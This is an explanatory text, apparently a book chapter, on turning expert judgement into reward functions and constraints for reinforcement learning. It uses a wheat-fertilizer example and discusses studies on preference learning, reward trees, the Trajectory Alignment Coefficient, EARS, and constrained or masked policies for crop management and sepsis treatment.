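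### Swing weighting

A question such as "How important is yield compared with the number of passes?" has no definite answer, because it leaves out how much yield and how many passes are at stake. Decision analysts, who advise organizations on complicated choices, supply the missing amounts through *swing weighting*. The agronomist imagines a season in which every feature is at its worst realistic level, then names the one she would most like to move to its best level. That swing gets 100 points, and she rates the others against it. Dividing the worth of each swing by its size gives a weight per unit, as in these invented answers:

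| Feature | Worst to best | Points | Worth in grain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 8,500 to 9,500 kg | 100 | 1,000 kg | 1 per kg |
| Passes | 11 to 3 | 40 | 400 kg | −50 per pass |
| Nitrogen | 230 to 180 kg | 10 | 100 kg | −2 per kg |

The points depend on the range. If the agronomist were considering only plans with three to five passes, the swing would cover two passes, worth 100 kg, and should get 10 points. If she gave it 40 again because passes are "important", she would be valuing each pass at 200 kg instead of 50 kg.

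*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, British government guidance on comparing policy options, describes swing weighting as an exercise for a group of subject experts and decision makers. The group explores the trade-offs and checks whether the preferred option still ranks first under other scenarios.

### Weights from choices

Swing weighting still requires numbers from the expert. A plain choice between plans A and B already limits what a pass can cost. Let p be the cost of one pass in kilograms of grain. The original formula gave A 8,640 and B 8,820, so with passes included the scores are

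A: 8,640 − 4p

B: 8,820 − 11p

If the agronomist prefers A, then 7p must be more than 180, so p, the weight on each pass, is more than 180/7 ≈ 25.7 kg. If she would also accept one extra pass for a gain of 60 kg in the rest of the score, then p is less than 60 kg. These two choices narrow the weight to between 25.7 and 60 kg without her having to state a figure.

This reasoning treats every answer as exact, but people slip, and they may choose differently on another day when two plans are nearly equal. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this by making each choice a matter of probability:

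P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)) / s))

R is the total reward of a plan, and s expresses how noisy the expert's choices are. Two plans with equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If A's reward is higher by s, the probability that she chooses A is 73%, and if it is higher by three times s, 95%. To learn the weights, the researcher looks for those that minimize the *loss*

loss = −Σ log P(the choice the expert made)

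where the sum runs over all her choices. Weights that made her actual choices look unlikely get a high loss. With s set at 50 kg, the agronomist's two answers give these results:

| Cost of a pass (kg) | Probability of preferring A to B | Probability of accepting the extra pass for 60 kg | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 77% | 3.89 |
| 30 | 65% | 65% | 0.88 |
| 45 | 94% | 57% | 0.62 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 31% | 1.17 |

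The best fit is about 45 kg. A third answer that contradicted the first two would shift this estimate, whereas the exact method would rule out every value.

The same procedure works when R is a neural network with thousands of weights, and most research on learning rewards from preferences uses it. The procedure assumes that people choose by total reward and make errors of one particular kind. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) warn that the learned reward may be poor if the model describes people's choices poorly. They tested with human participants whether researchers can influence people to choose more as the model predicts.

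### Choosing the next question

In *active learning*, the expert's answers so far determine the next question. Once the agronomist has accepted an extra pass for 60 kg, asking whether she would accept one for 500 kg adds no information. Asking about 43 kg, near the middle of the remaining range, halves the range whatever she answers. Three such questions would leave it about 4 kg wide.

With several unknown weights there is no single midpoint, so the program looks for a pair of plans that the remaining candidate weights rank differently. One method computes the smallest and largest difference in reward between two plans under any weights that fit the answers so far. If one is negative and the other positive, some candidates rank the first plan higher and others the second, so the expert's answer will eliminate some of them. For A against B, the difference now lies between 0 and 240 kg, always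 in A's favour, so asking again would be pointless. For an extra pass that gains 43 kg, it runs from about −17 to +17 kg, so the question is worth asking. When answers are noisy, a program can instead fit several reward models to the same choices and ask about the pair for which their predicted choice probabilities vary most.

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) also favor plans that might be very good when choosing what to ask the expert. Their program estimates the quality of each recorded run, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and asks more often about the runs with the highest totals. Because this draws the expert's attention to runs that the current reward overrates, which are the ones an optimizer would choose by mistake, the program would have asked about Plan B early.

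### What experts have compared

The largest of these exercises with working specialists was in drug discovery. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) collected feedback from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis over several months. For each answer, a chemist saw two molecules and chose which to take further in an imagined early screening campaign. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, which reuses the data, reports more than 5,000 answers. The researchers trained a model to rank molecules as the chemists did, and used its scores to decide which compounds to pursue first and to steer a program that designs new ones. They designed the question so that chemists would answer quickly and by feel. This suits limits that experts recognize at a glance, but gives chemists little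 time to think of exceptions.

Clinical versions need more care over what the expert sees. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) describes a design where clinicians read a short, fixed summary of the patient and compare two sets of outcomes without seeing which treatment produced each. They get a summary because the full record would be too much to read, and some of it affects how well a treatment works but not how its results should be weighed. The method then estimates the probability that a clinician prefers one set of outcomes to the other, which allows for both inconsistent choices by one clinician and disagreement between clinicians.

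Hiding the treatment keeps a clinician's opinion of a drug out of her judgement of its results, but it also prevents her from expressing limits on the treatment itself. A doctor who avoids an infusion because the night staff handle it badly cannot show this by choosing between two sets of outcomes, unless those outcomes include the staff's difficulties. Similarly, the agronomist in the wheat example could not object to eleven passes if she saw only yield and profit.

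Researchers sometimes generate the choices from records. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) presents a reward for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, learned with the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers scored each patient's course of treatment from the clinical narrative and counted the higher-scoring course in each pair as preferred. They kept only pairs whose scores differed enough, and gave more weight to those with larger differences. This yields far more comparisons than clinicians could make by hand, but no clinician chose between two courses, so the learned reward can reflect only what the notes and the scoring captured.

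### Comparing simulated flights

Pilots of fast jets are a natural test case because experts "know good handling when they see it" but cannot always explain it. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) presents a method for learning such judgements from comparisons between simulated flights. No pilots took part in the experiments, because collecting enough answers from them would have been expensive and hard to organize. The researchers instead generated all the choices with three formulas they had written, which they called oracles.

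The three tasks were following a jet on a straight path, chasing one that moved erratically, and approaching a runway. Each task had its own formula. The researchers consulted aerospace engineers to define 30 features, such as distance, altitude and roll angle. After each new flight, they used the formula to compare it with randomly chosen earlier ones, making up to 1,000 comparisons over 200 flights. They ran the experiment ten times for each task.

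The program used these choices to build a *reward tree*, a set of yes-or-no rules that sorts every moment of a flight into a group and gives each group a reward. It first used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a total score for each flight. It then split the moments into groups by one feature at a time, at each step choosing the rule that led to the fewest wrong predictions of the choices. Each group's reward is an average of the flights' scores per moment, with more weight on flights that spent longer in the group. Finally, the program removed rules that added little.

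The resulting trees had about 20 groups, few enough for a person to read. The researchers compared controllers that used the trees with one that used the formula itself and one that acted at random. The tree-based controllers typically fell short of the formula-based one by 12% of the gap between those two in the following task, 4% in the chase and 5% in the landing. Neural networks that learned from comparisons in the same way fell short by 1% or less, but nobody can read how they reach their outputs.

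The best tree for the chase recovered one of the formula's priorities from the comparisons but missed another. The formula had a large penalty for flying below an altitude of 50, and the tree contained exactly this threshold. In all 49 comparisons that tested it most directly, the formula had given the better score to the flight that stayed higher. Only 8 of 500 later flights dropped below 50. The formula also favoured staying at a distance of 20 from the other jet, but the shortest distance in any of the tree's rules was 43.3. Bewley and colleagues suggest that too few comparisons bore on this difference, and that actively chosen questions might have revealed it.

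The method tolerated wrong answers in up to about a fifth of comparisons, and it did not get much worse with only a quarter of the data. Both results are encouraging for work with pilots, but the errors were simulated. All the formulas used features from the list of 30, so a good solution was always available, but a pilot might care about something the engineers had not measured.

### Scoring a reward against an expert's choices

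Choices can also test a reward that somebody has written by hand. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how far a reward function ranks pairs of trajectories, meaning complete courses of events, in the same order as an expert. It puts a number on the check that Knox recommends:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If the wheat formula's ranking matched the agronomist's on seven of ten pairs and reversed it on three, with no ties, the coefficient would be (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. An engineer can see the coefficient immediately after changing a weight, without training an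 optimizer.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether seeing the coefficient helps people set reward weights. They asked 11 people who use reinforcement learning in their work or research to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. The weights had to match the preferences of a "domain expert", one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Each participant could study 15 of these comparisons and saw the total reward that their current weights gave to each trajectory. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient.

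The researchers then trained controllers on each person's final weights and counted how often the craft touched down with at least one leg on the pad.

| | With the score | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Average landing success | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Average number of adjustments | 44 | 50 |

Participants who saw the score also reported a workload about 30% lower. The difference in landing success was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its true size is very uncertain, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.20. The score only summarized information that both groups had, since participants in either group could have compared the rewards pair by pair.

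The task left out the hardest parts of working with a real expert. The researchers gave participants all eight features and assumed these were enough, so nobody had to discover a missing one. Even so, people with advanced degrees needed more than 40 attempts to balance them, and an agronomist's formula might easily have as many features.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had a program choose the weights by maximizing a smooth version of the coefficient, which limits the penalty from any one pair. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the penalty for contradicting the agronomist keeps growing with the predicted difference between the plans, so if she accidentally clicks on the wrong plan in an easy comparison, that one answer can change the weights a lot. In three standard simulations, rewards learned with the smooth coefficient did as well as or better than rewards learned with the Bradley–Terry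 loss, and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 they captured different driving styles more distinctly.

### Comparing outcomes that never happened

Comparing trajectories requires producing them, including bad ones. A researcher cannot ruin a field with eleven passes, or let a patient's glucose fall dangerously low, to learn how bad an expert considers the result. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, avoid this with a method called EARS, in which experts choose between imagined outcomes.

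It begins by building a list of features. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They are given a short description of the task and of what the system can observe, and they follow a fixed series of prompts. They propose objectives people might have, discard those the available data cannot measure, and write the rest as small computer functions. For a pandemic, the features might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The models also guess the lowest and highest total each feature could plausibly reach.

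To learn the weights, a program then draws hypothetical outcomes at random from those ranges and picks the pair it is most uncertain about. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, which the researchers expected would make them easier to compare. A person or a machine chooses one of them, the program updates the weights, and the process repeats.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on the insulin, pandemic and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, with two target rewards for each. They compared it with simply asking a language model, Gemini 3, to write the reward from a description of the objectives. One description was of the kind a careful person might write. Another model wrote the second, more detailed description after reading the target formula, and it included explicit trade-offs. In EARS, Gemini 3 read the same description and made the choices between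 imagined outcomes. The researchers scored each reward by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, using 500 simulated trajectories and the target formula in place of an expert. With the detailed description, the results were as follows:

| Target reward | Reward written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, mainly health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mainly cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic, with political cost | near 0 | 0.32 |
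| Pandemic, without political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, speed with safe and smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The benefit is clearest for the first insulin reward. With the more ordinary description, the directly written reward scored 0.27 and EARS scored 0.85. The extra detail did not help the directly written reward, which scored 0.16 with no description of the objectives. The text required a "non-linear transformation" of glucose levels but did not give the formula, so a model writing the reward had to guess it. Similarly, an engineer who has read an expert's careful account of what matters often still has to choose the numbers.

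EARS did not always score highest. With the ordinary description of safe, smooth traffic, it scored about zero, while direct writing scored 0.27. EARS also did poorly on the pandemic reward that includes a political cost for tightening restrictions while infections are low. Pan and colleagues' faulty pandemic reward lacked this cost.

The scores depended heavily on the list of features. In another experiment, the researchers used the target formula to generate 2,000 noisy choices, and EARS scored 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards. When they skipped the first stage and used the simulator's raw measurements as features, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07. Many of those measurements were irrelevant, and the program used its questions on them. The scores from this experiment may be somewhat inflated. The target formula could not be applied directly to imagined outcomes, so the researchers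 fitted a substitute to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories that they later used for scoring.

No human expert compared outcomes for EARS, and the researchers did not train policies on the rewards it produced. Such training could have exposed faults in the rewards, because a reward can rank recorded trajectories well and still fail once an optimizer searches for unusual ones, as Laidlaw and colleagues showed. The 500 trajectories came from programs that were learning to maximize the target reward, so they may include few of the strange plans that a faulty reward would encourage.

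### What choices cannot reveal

A program that learns from comparisons cannot weight a feature that nobody has listed, and it may attribute that feature's effect to another one. Suppose the wheat formula contains only yield and nitrogen, and the agronomist prefers A to B because of the passes. A produces 200 kg less grain and uses 10 kg less nitrogen, so the program infers that saving a kilogram of nitrogen is worth more than 20 kg of grain, when the true figure is 2. An optimizer with this weight would apply far too little nitrogen. More choices of the same kind would make the error look better supported. To correct it, someone has to ask her why she chose A, or show her pairs that differ only in nitrogen.

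Totals can also hide a feature. The insulin simulations in the EARS study lasted 5,760 steps, and an imagined outcome gives only one total per feature for the whole period. Two patients may receive the same total insulin, one in well-spaced doses and the other in doses that overlap dangerously. An endocrinologist who saw only the totals would not know to object to the second unless one of the features counted overlapping doses.

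Experts may also misjudge outcomes they have never seen. EARS samples each feature separately, so an agronomist could be asked to choose between 9,500 kg of wheat grown with no nitrogen and 8,800 kg grown with 200 kg of nitrogen. She may reject the first because she does not believe it, and the program would record her disbelief as a preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that impossible outcomes can still be useful for learning weights, but they acknowledge that it is an open question whether people can reason about them, and call for a study with domain experts. The number of questions is also a difficulty. The experiments with EARS used 1,000 or 2,000 choices, and at one minute each, 1,000 would take an expert about 17 hours.

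Finally, a weighted sum treats every limit as a penalty that a large enough gain can outweigh. Suppose the contractor can come only five times, so the agronomist will accept a fifth pass for 60 kg but refuses a sixth even for 1,000 kg. No single penalty per pass fits both answers, since it would have to be below 60 kg and above 1,000 kg. With s at 50 kg, the Bradley–Terry loss is about 19 for almost any penalty between those figures, compared with 0.62 for her earlier pair of answers. A loss that high suggests that the formula has the wrong form, but it appears only if somebody asks about the sixth pass. If all her choices had concerned plans with three to five passes, a penalty of 45 kg would have fitted them well, and the optimizer would have added a sixth pass for any gain above 45 kg. A reward tree could represent the cut-off, as the altitude floor shows, but it would still only give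 plans beyond it a low reward, not forbid them.

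## Should an expert's limit be a penalty or a constraint?

The agronomist would accept a fifth pass if the gain were large enough, and a penalty can express that tradeoff. No gain would justify a sixth pass, so the objective needs a constraint that rules it out.

The two original plans for the wheat field show how far a penalty can go. Suppose the engineer subtracts 30 kg for each pass:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
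|---|---|---|
| Passes | 4 | 11 |
| Reward before the penalty | 8,640 | 8,820 |
| Penalty | 4 × 30 = 120 | 11 × 30 = 330 |
| Reward after the penalty | 8,520 | 8,490 |

Plan A now wins by 30 kg. But B's penalties are only 210 kg higher than A's, so B wins again if its yield advantage before penalties exceeds 210 kg. If that advantage grows from 180 to 400 kg, for example, B wins by 190 kg. A cap of four passes rules out plan B in both cases. To get the same protection from a penalty, the engineer would have to know the largest gain the optimizer could find from extra passes.

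### Constrained reinforcement learning

The states, actions and rewards of the wheat example, together with the probability that each action leads from one state to another, form a *Markov decision process*. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more cost functions, each with a threshold. The optimizer then looks for the policy that achieves

the highest E[Σ reward], subject to E[Σ costᵢ] ≤ dᵢ for every limit i

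where E stands for the expected value, the sums run over the season, and dᵢ is the threshold for limit i. In the wheat field, the cost could be 1 for every pass after the fourth, with a threshold of 0.

The threshold applies to an average over all the seasons that might occur. If it were 1, a policy could keep to four passes in four seasons out of five and make nine in the fifth. A threshold of 0 prevents this, because costs cannot be negative and can average 0 only if they are 0 in practically every season.

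Many programs solve such problems by the *Lagrangian method*, which turns each constraint into a penalty and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. The optimizer maximizes

reward − λ × (cost − d)

and after each round the program updates λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*:

λ ← λ + α × (cost − d)

Here α sets the size of the steps, and λ may not fall below zero. As long as the policy breaks the limit, the cost is above d and λ rises. If the policy stays below the limit with room to spare, λ falls again. With α set at 2, training on the two wheat plans would go like this:

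| Round | λ (kg per extra pass) | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred plan | Passes over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8,640 | 8,820 | B | 7 |
| 2 | 14 | 8,640 | 8,722 | B | 7 |
| 3 | 28 | 8,640 | 8,624 | A | 0 |

After the third round λ stays at 28. If B's original advantage had been 400 kg, λ would have kept rising to 70 before A scored higher. The agronomist therefore has to supply only the cap, and training finds a penalty large enough to enforce it. She also learns how much reward the cap sacrifices, which here is 180 kg to avoid seven passes, or about 26 kg per pass. If that seems too much, she may want to reconsider the cap.

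The method has two weaknesses. First, the optimizer learns the limit by breaking it, so it needs a simulator or some other place where breaking it does no harm. Second, λ affects only training, so nothing in the finished policy prevents a fifth pass in a season unlike those it trained on.

### Four applications a season for Dutch wheat

Researchers in Wageningen have used the Lagrangian method on a problem very close to the invented one. In *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*, Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025) trained policies to fertilize simulated winter wheat at Lelystad in the Netherlands. Each week the policy chose a dose between 0 and 80 kg of nitrogen per hectare, in steps of 10. It had to respect two limits, both with a threshold of zero: it could fertilize at most four times a season, about as often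 as farmers do, and only between the crop's emergence and flowering.

The researchers had good reasons for both limits. In early experiments, policies improved their efficiency score by holding back nitrogen until the end of the season, then fertilized just before harvest. Small daily doses would best match the crop's uptake, but the labour and machinery would cost too much. Earlier reinforcement learning planners without such limits had recommended fertilizing more often than a farmer could manage, which makes plan B more plausible.

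The reward used two measures of how well the crop used its nitrogen. *Nitrogen use efficiency* is the nitrogen in the harvested grain divided by the nitrogen that went in through seed, fertilizer and deposition from the air. The target was 0.5 to 0.9, since a lower value means waste and a higher one means the crop may be depleting the soil. *Nitrogen surplus* is the input minus the nitrogen in the grain, with a target of 0 to 40 kg. Yield added to the reward only if both measures were within their targets. This condition is another way to write a limit, because extra yield cannot make up for a missed target.

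Baja and colleagues combined the multipliers with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One neural network set the doses, a second predicted future reward, and a third, the *constraint critic*, predicted future costs. Training took three million simulated weeks with randomly generated weather, and the researchers repeated it ten times. They then tested the policies on real weather from 1983 to 2021.

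They compared the result with a fixed schedule of three doses from field experiments, which is hard to beat because it suits that particular site. As an upper bound, they used a search that knew the whole season's weather in advance and could fertilize three times. They also trained three policies with reward functions from earlier research. The medians were:

| Policy | Yield (kg) | Nitrogen spread (kg) | Surplus (kg) | Efficiency |
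|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for efficiency | 9,430 | 190 | 27 | 0.87 |
| Trained for extra yield | 9,610 | 210 | 50 | 0.79 |
| Trained for yield and low nitrogen losses | 9,050 | 140 | −11 | 1.07 |
| Trained for profit | 9,930 | 290 | 120 | 0.61 |
| Fixed schedule | 9,610 | 220 | 53 | 0.78 |
| Search with perfect foresight | 9,730 | 202 | 40 | 0.83 |

Compared with the fixed schedule, the efficiency policy produced about 150 kg less grain, used 30 kg less nitrogen and cut the surplus by 27 kg. Profit and nitrogen losses did not differ significantly. In 10 of the test years, the policy overshot the target with an efficiency above 0.9, which risks depleting the soil. The fixed schedule stayed within the target every year.

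There is little evidence that the policies kept to the two limits. Baja and colleagues plotted the applications for only one season, 2020, when both the efficiency policy and the extra-yield policy complied, and they reported no count of violations over the 39 years. The efficiency policy still missed its targets that season. It had already spread 190 kg when extreme rain on the day of flowering stopped the crop from taking up nitrogen.

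The three policies with older rewards had two further constraints, meant to keep efficiency and surplus within their targets. These did not work well, as the profit policy's surplus of 120 kg shows. The constraint critic could not predict either measure accurately, even with full data on nitrogen inputs and outputs. Both measures are known only at harvest, which probably makes them much harder to learn than a count of applications. The researchers concluded that such measures belong in the reward, where they give a stronger signal.

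As printed, the formulas for these two constraints set each cost to 1 when the measure is *inside* its target range, so a policy would incur a cost for meeting the target. The accompanying text describes the opposite, so this is most likely a misprint. If the code contained the same error, however, we could learn little about the method from the failure of these constraints.

The efficiency policy performed well with different amounts of nitrogen in the soil at sowing, but less well with different soil textures. On coarse, fast-draining soil, its yield fell to 7,730 kg, compared with 8,540 kg for the fixed schedule, and its surplus rose to 55 kg, above the target but below the schedule's 78 kg. On fine soil, the median surplus was within the target but varied widely. The policy had trained on only one soil profile, and nobody has tried it in a real field.

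### When a large penalty is not enough

An engineer might try to avoid multipliers by making the penalty very large. Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025), in *WOFOSTGym*, tried this in a crop simulator built on the same growth model that the Wageningen group used. In one experiment, the reward was the yield, with a large deduction if the season's total exceeded 80 kg of fertilizer per hectare or 40 cm of water. A simple rule that applied fertilizer and water until it reached the thresholds never exceeded them, but the trained policies earned a higher average reward. A penalty can work well for a limit like this because the policy can observe the running total and stop in time.

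The second experiment concerned fertilizer runoff from a potato field, which happens when rain or irrigation falls while fertilizer is lying on the surface. The policy lost 10,000 points each time this happened. It did better when it could observe both the rainfall and the fertilizer on the surface, but still caused some days of runoff, on average over 15 seasons. This is probably because it had data on past rain but no forecast, so it could spread fertilizer on a dry day and lose it to the next shower. A larger penalty would not have supplied the forecast, and a constraint would have the same problem, since a program can't block a dose because of rain that nobody has predicted.

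Solow and colleagues also trained three policies to imitate another program, which grew barley under strict limits and never exceeded them. The best of the three still exceeded the limits on an average of 0.33 days a season, and the worst on 4.5, so the policies did not reliably learn the limits from examples that always complied.

### Forbidding actions outright

*Action masking* removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. The policy doesn't have to learn the limit and can't break it during training.

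*Crop rotation optimization for organic farming systems by combining model-based reinforcement learning* (Wagner, 2024), a thesis from the technical university in Vienna, describes a planner that treats farming rules as constraints. The planner chooses among 24 crops for one field over ten years. Before each choice, a separate program checks rules from the farming literature, such as how many years must pass before the same crop returns, how often related crops may appear, and whether there is still time to sow. It removes every crop that would break a rule, and the learned policy picks from the rest. Fast learning matters here because a real field provides only one observation a year, so a typical reinforcement learning program would need hundreds of years to adapt to it.

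In simulations of Austrian farms, Wagner tested six types of learner over 180 ten-year sequences, and each earned more with the filter than without it. On dry, light soil, the unfiltered learners all earned less than a program that chose at random among the permitted crops. The rules alone were not enough either, since on better soil the basic filtered learners overtook random permitted choices after about 30 sequences.

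However, the filter had two gaps. The program applied it less often as training went on, to let the learner explore, and dropped it completely if no crop passed. In one very profitable run, the planner scheduled potatoes in years 1, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which broke the rule on breaks between potato crops. The simulator lowers the yield for such a breach, in year 8 to 76% of normal, but potato prices were high enough that the crop was still profitable. Wagner considered the choice economically justified. In effect, the simulator treats the rotation rules as penalties, and the price of potatoes outweighed them. A farmer who leaves long breaks to keep pests from building up might not agree that the harm is limited to one season's lost yield. By contrast, the simulator treats Austria's legal limit of 170 kg of nitrogen per hectare as a constraint that holds whatever the prices.

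Wagner also describes an earlier planner for Austrian farms that relied on penalties for broken rules. Experienced farmers who reviewed its proposals found many of them realistic, but some put crops in an order that made no sense to them.

Masking suits limits that a program can check from the current state and the proposed action. A program can enforce a cap of four passes by counting them, but it can't check a limit on the nitrogen surplus at harvest in this way, because in April nobody knows which dose will exceed it. Baja and colleagues also caution that if engineers build limits into the environment, the optimizer explores less and has less chance to learn why an action is poor. They therefore preferred to make the limits part of training.

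### Safety limits in treating sepsis

Hospital researchers have used all three approaches for sepsis. The *AI Clinician*, a research system published in 2018, learned from intensive care records how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give patients. Its reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and negative if not. Because the reward contained no limits on individual doses, the system could learn to avoid a dangerous dose only through its effect on survival.

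Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, added some. Clinicians helped them to define four hazardous decisions, two of giving too little and two of giving too much. The researchers then counted how often doctors had made these decisions in the records:

| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians made the decision |
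|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

They subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision and retrained the system. They had found the figure by trial and error, as a penalty just large enough to change the recommendations. Among 984,269 decision points, the results were:

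| | Hazardous decisions |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| AI Clinician with penalties | 18,929 |

Retraining with the penalty removed only about 6% of the original system's hazardous decisions, leaving 12% fewer than the clinicians made. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians, though such estimates from past records can be unreliable. All four hazards depend only on the patient's current measurements and the proposed dose, so a mask could in principle have blocked all 18,929 hazardous decisions that remained.

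It is less clear whether it should have done so. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated in 53.7% of the cases that the first rule counts as dangerous, which is hard to explain by carelessness alone. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill in other respects, and suggest that doctors may have tolerated the low pressure for that reason. Some of the patients were probably at the end of life, although the researchers had tried to exclude them. Doctors may also raise blood pressure deliberately after certain brain haemorrhages, which would look like a breach of the second rule. In each case the written rule may lack an exception that clinicians follow without stating it. But time pressure and shortages could also have led to undertreatment, and any method that infers limits from behaviour has to deal with the fact that wise exceptions and mistakes can look the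 same in the records.

The thresholds are also uncertain. The first rule counts a mean arterial pressure below 55 as low, but doctors have no agreed cut-off, so the researchers repeated their comparison of the original system with clinicians over a range of values. An absolute ban at 55 would apply to a patient at 54 but not to one at 56.

More recent work has used constraints. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, modelled sepsis treatment as a constrained Markov decision process and learned a policy from the records of 18,923 intensive care stays. Their cost functions represented two physiological limits, oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight an hour. Another constraint kept the policy close to combinations of patient condition and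 treatment that appear in the records.

The policy also needed the constraint on staying near recorded practice. With only the two physiological limits, it produced fewer unsafe readings in simulation, but its doses almost never matched those of clinicians, and its average reward was 7.7 compared with their 73.5. It had moved into situations where the model of the patient had no supporting data. With the constraint added, the policy agreed with clinicians 55% of the time and its reward rose to 111. A similar policy that stayed near recorded practice but had no physiological limits also reduced unsafe readings. This fits what Laidlaw and colleagues found with insulin, where staying near ordinary practice substituted for limits that nobody had written down. The estimated mortality, 1.4% compared with 6.3% under standard care, again comes from past records, not from patients treated using the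 policy.

Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that a policy trained under constraints can still violate them often. They took four limits from international sepsis guidelines and trained a policy with the Lagrangian method on a benchmark built from intensive care records. Its violation rate was 22.9%, the lowest of the methods they compared. They then added a filter that checked each decision against the guidelines before carrying it out, and the rate fell to 0.4%. The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions, which in practice makes it a different policy, so researchers need to evaluate the policy and filter together.

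### When a penalty is the better choice

Constraints cause trouble when no plan can satisfy them. Suppose the agronomist asks for at most four passes, at most 40 kg of nitrogen per pass, and at least 180 kg over the season. Four passes can deliver only 160 kg. Under the Lagrangian method, at least one cost would stay above its threshold, and its multiplier would keep rising until yield had little influence on the plan. A mask would eventually leave no permitted action. The Vienna planner ignored the filter in that situation, which suspends all the rules, including those it could still have kept. Penalties let the optimizer compare the breaches, here one extra pass against a shortfall of 20 kg, and choose the less serious one.

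Limits that make sense separately can also conflict. The agronomist may want no fertilizer after flowering and no tractor on wet soil, and a rainy spring may leave no day to fertilize that satisfies both. In sepsis, Festor and colleagues mention rapid fluid infusions in patients with heart failure as a hazard that a complete system should consider. If engineers turned this into a ban on all fluids for such patients, the ban would conflict with the rule against withholding fluid when blood pressure and central venous pressure are low. A doctor would weigh the two dangers for each patient. Penalties let an optimizer do something similar, provided their sizes reflect how serious each danger is.

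Experts would waive some limits for a good enough reason. A strict cap of four passes, for example, forbids a fifth that heavy rain can justify. If the agronomist can describe the exception, the engineer can write it into the constraint, for example by raising the cap to five after a certain amount of rain. If she cannot, a threshold above zero offers some flexibility. A threshold of 0.2 extra passes a season allows a fifth pass once every five years on average. The optimizer will tend to use the extra pass when it improves the objective most, but the agronomist may not agree with its choice of year.

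One objective can contain both kinds of limit. The agronomist's choices in the earlier example suggested a penalty of about 45 kg per pass, and the contractor can come only five times:

reward = yield − 2 × nitrogen − 45 × passes, subject to passes ≤ 5

A fifth pass that gains 60 kg before the penalty now improves the score by 15 kg, so the optimizer accepts it, as the expert would. The optimizer cannot make a sixth pass, whatever the gain. The engineer can find out which form a limit should take by asking the expert whether any gain would make her break it. Her answer may change with circumstances. If the contractor frees up another day, the engineer has to raise the cap to six passes but can leave the penalty as it is.

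## Can constraints be inferred from what experts do?

The agronomist's refusal of a sixth pass became known only because somebody asked about it. But farms and hospitals already keep records of past decisions, and the same limit may appear in them. If a sixth pass would have raised the reward year after year and the grower never made one, something probably ruled it out. An optimizer could then learn the limit from the records without taking up the agronomist's time.

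In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) inferred constraints from safe demonstrations of a task. They had a program sample other ways of doing the task that had a lower value on its cost function. Since the demonstrator had passed up these alternatives, the researchers treated them as unsafe and computed a forbidden region consistent with both the demonstrations and the alternatives.

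### From rewards to constraints

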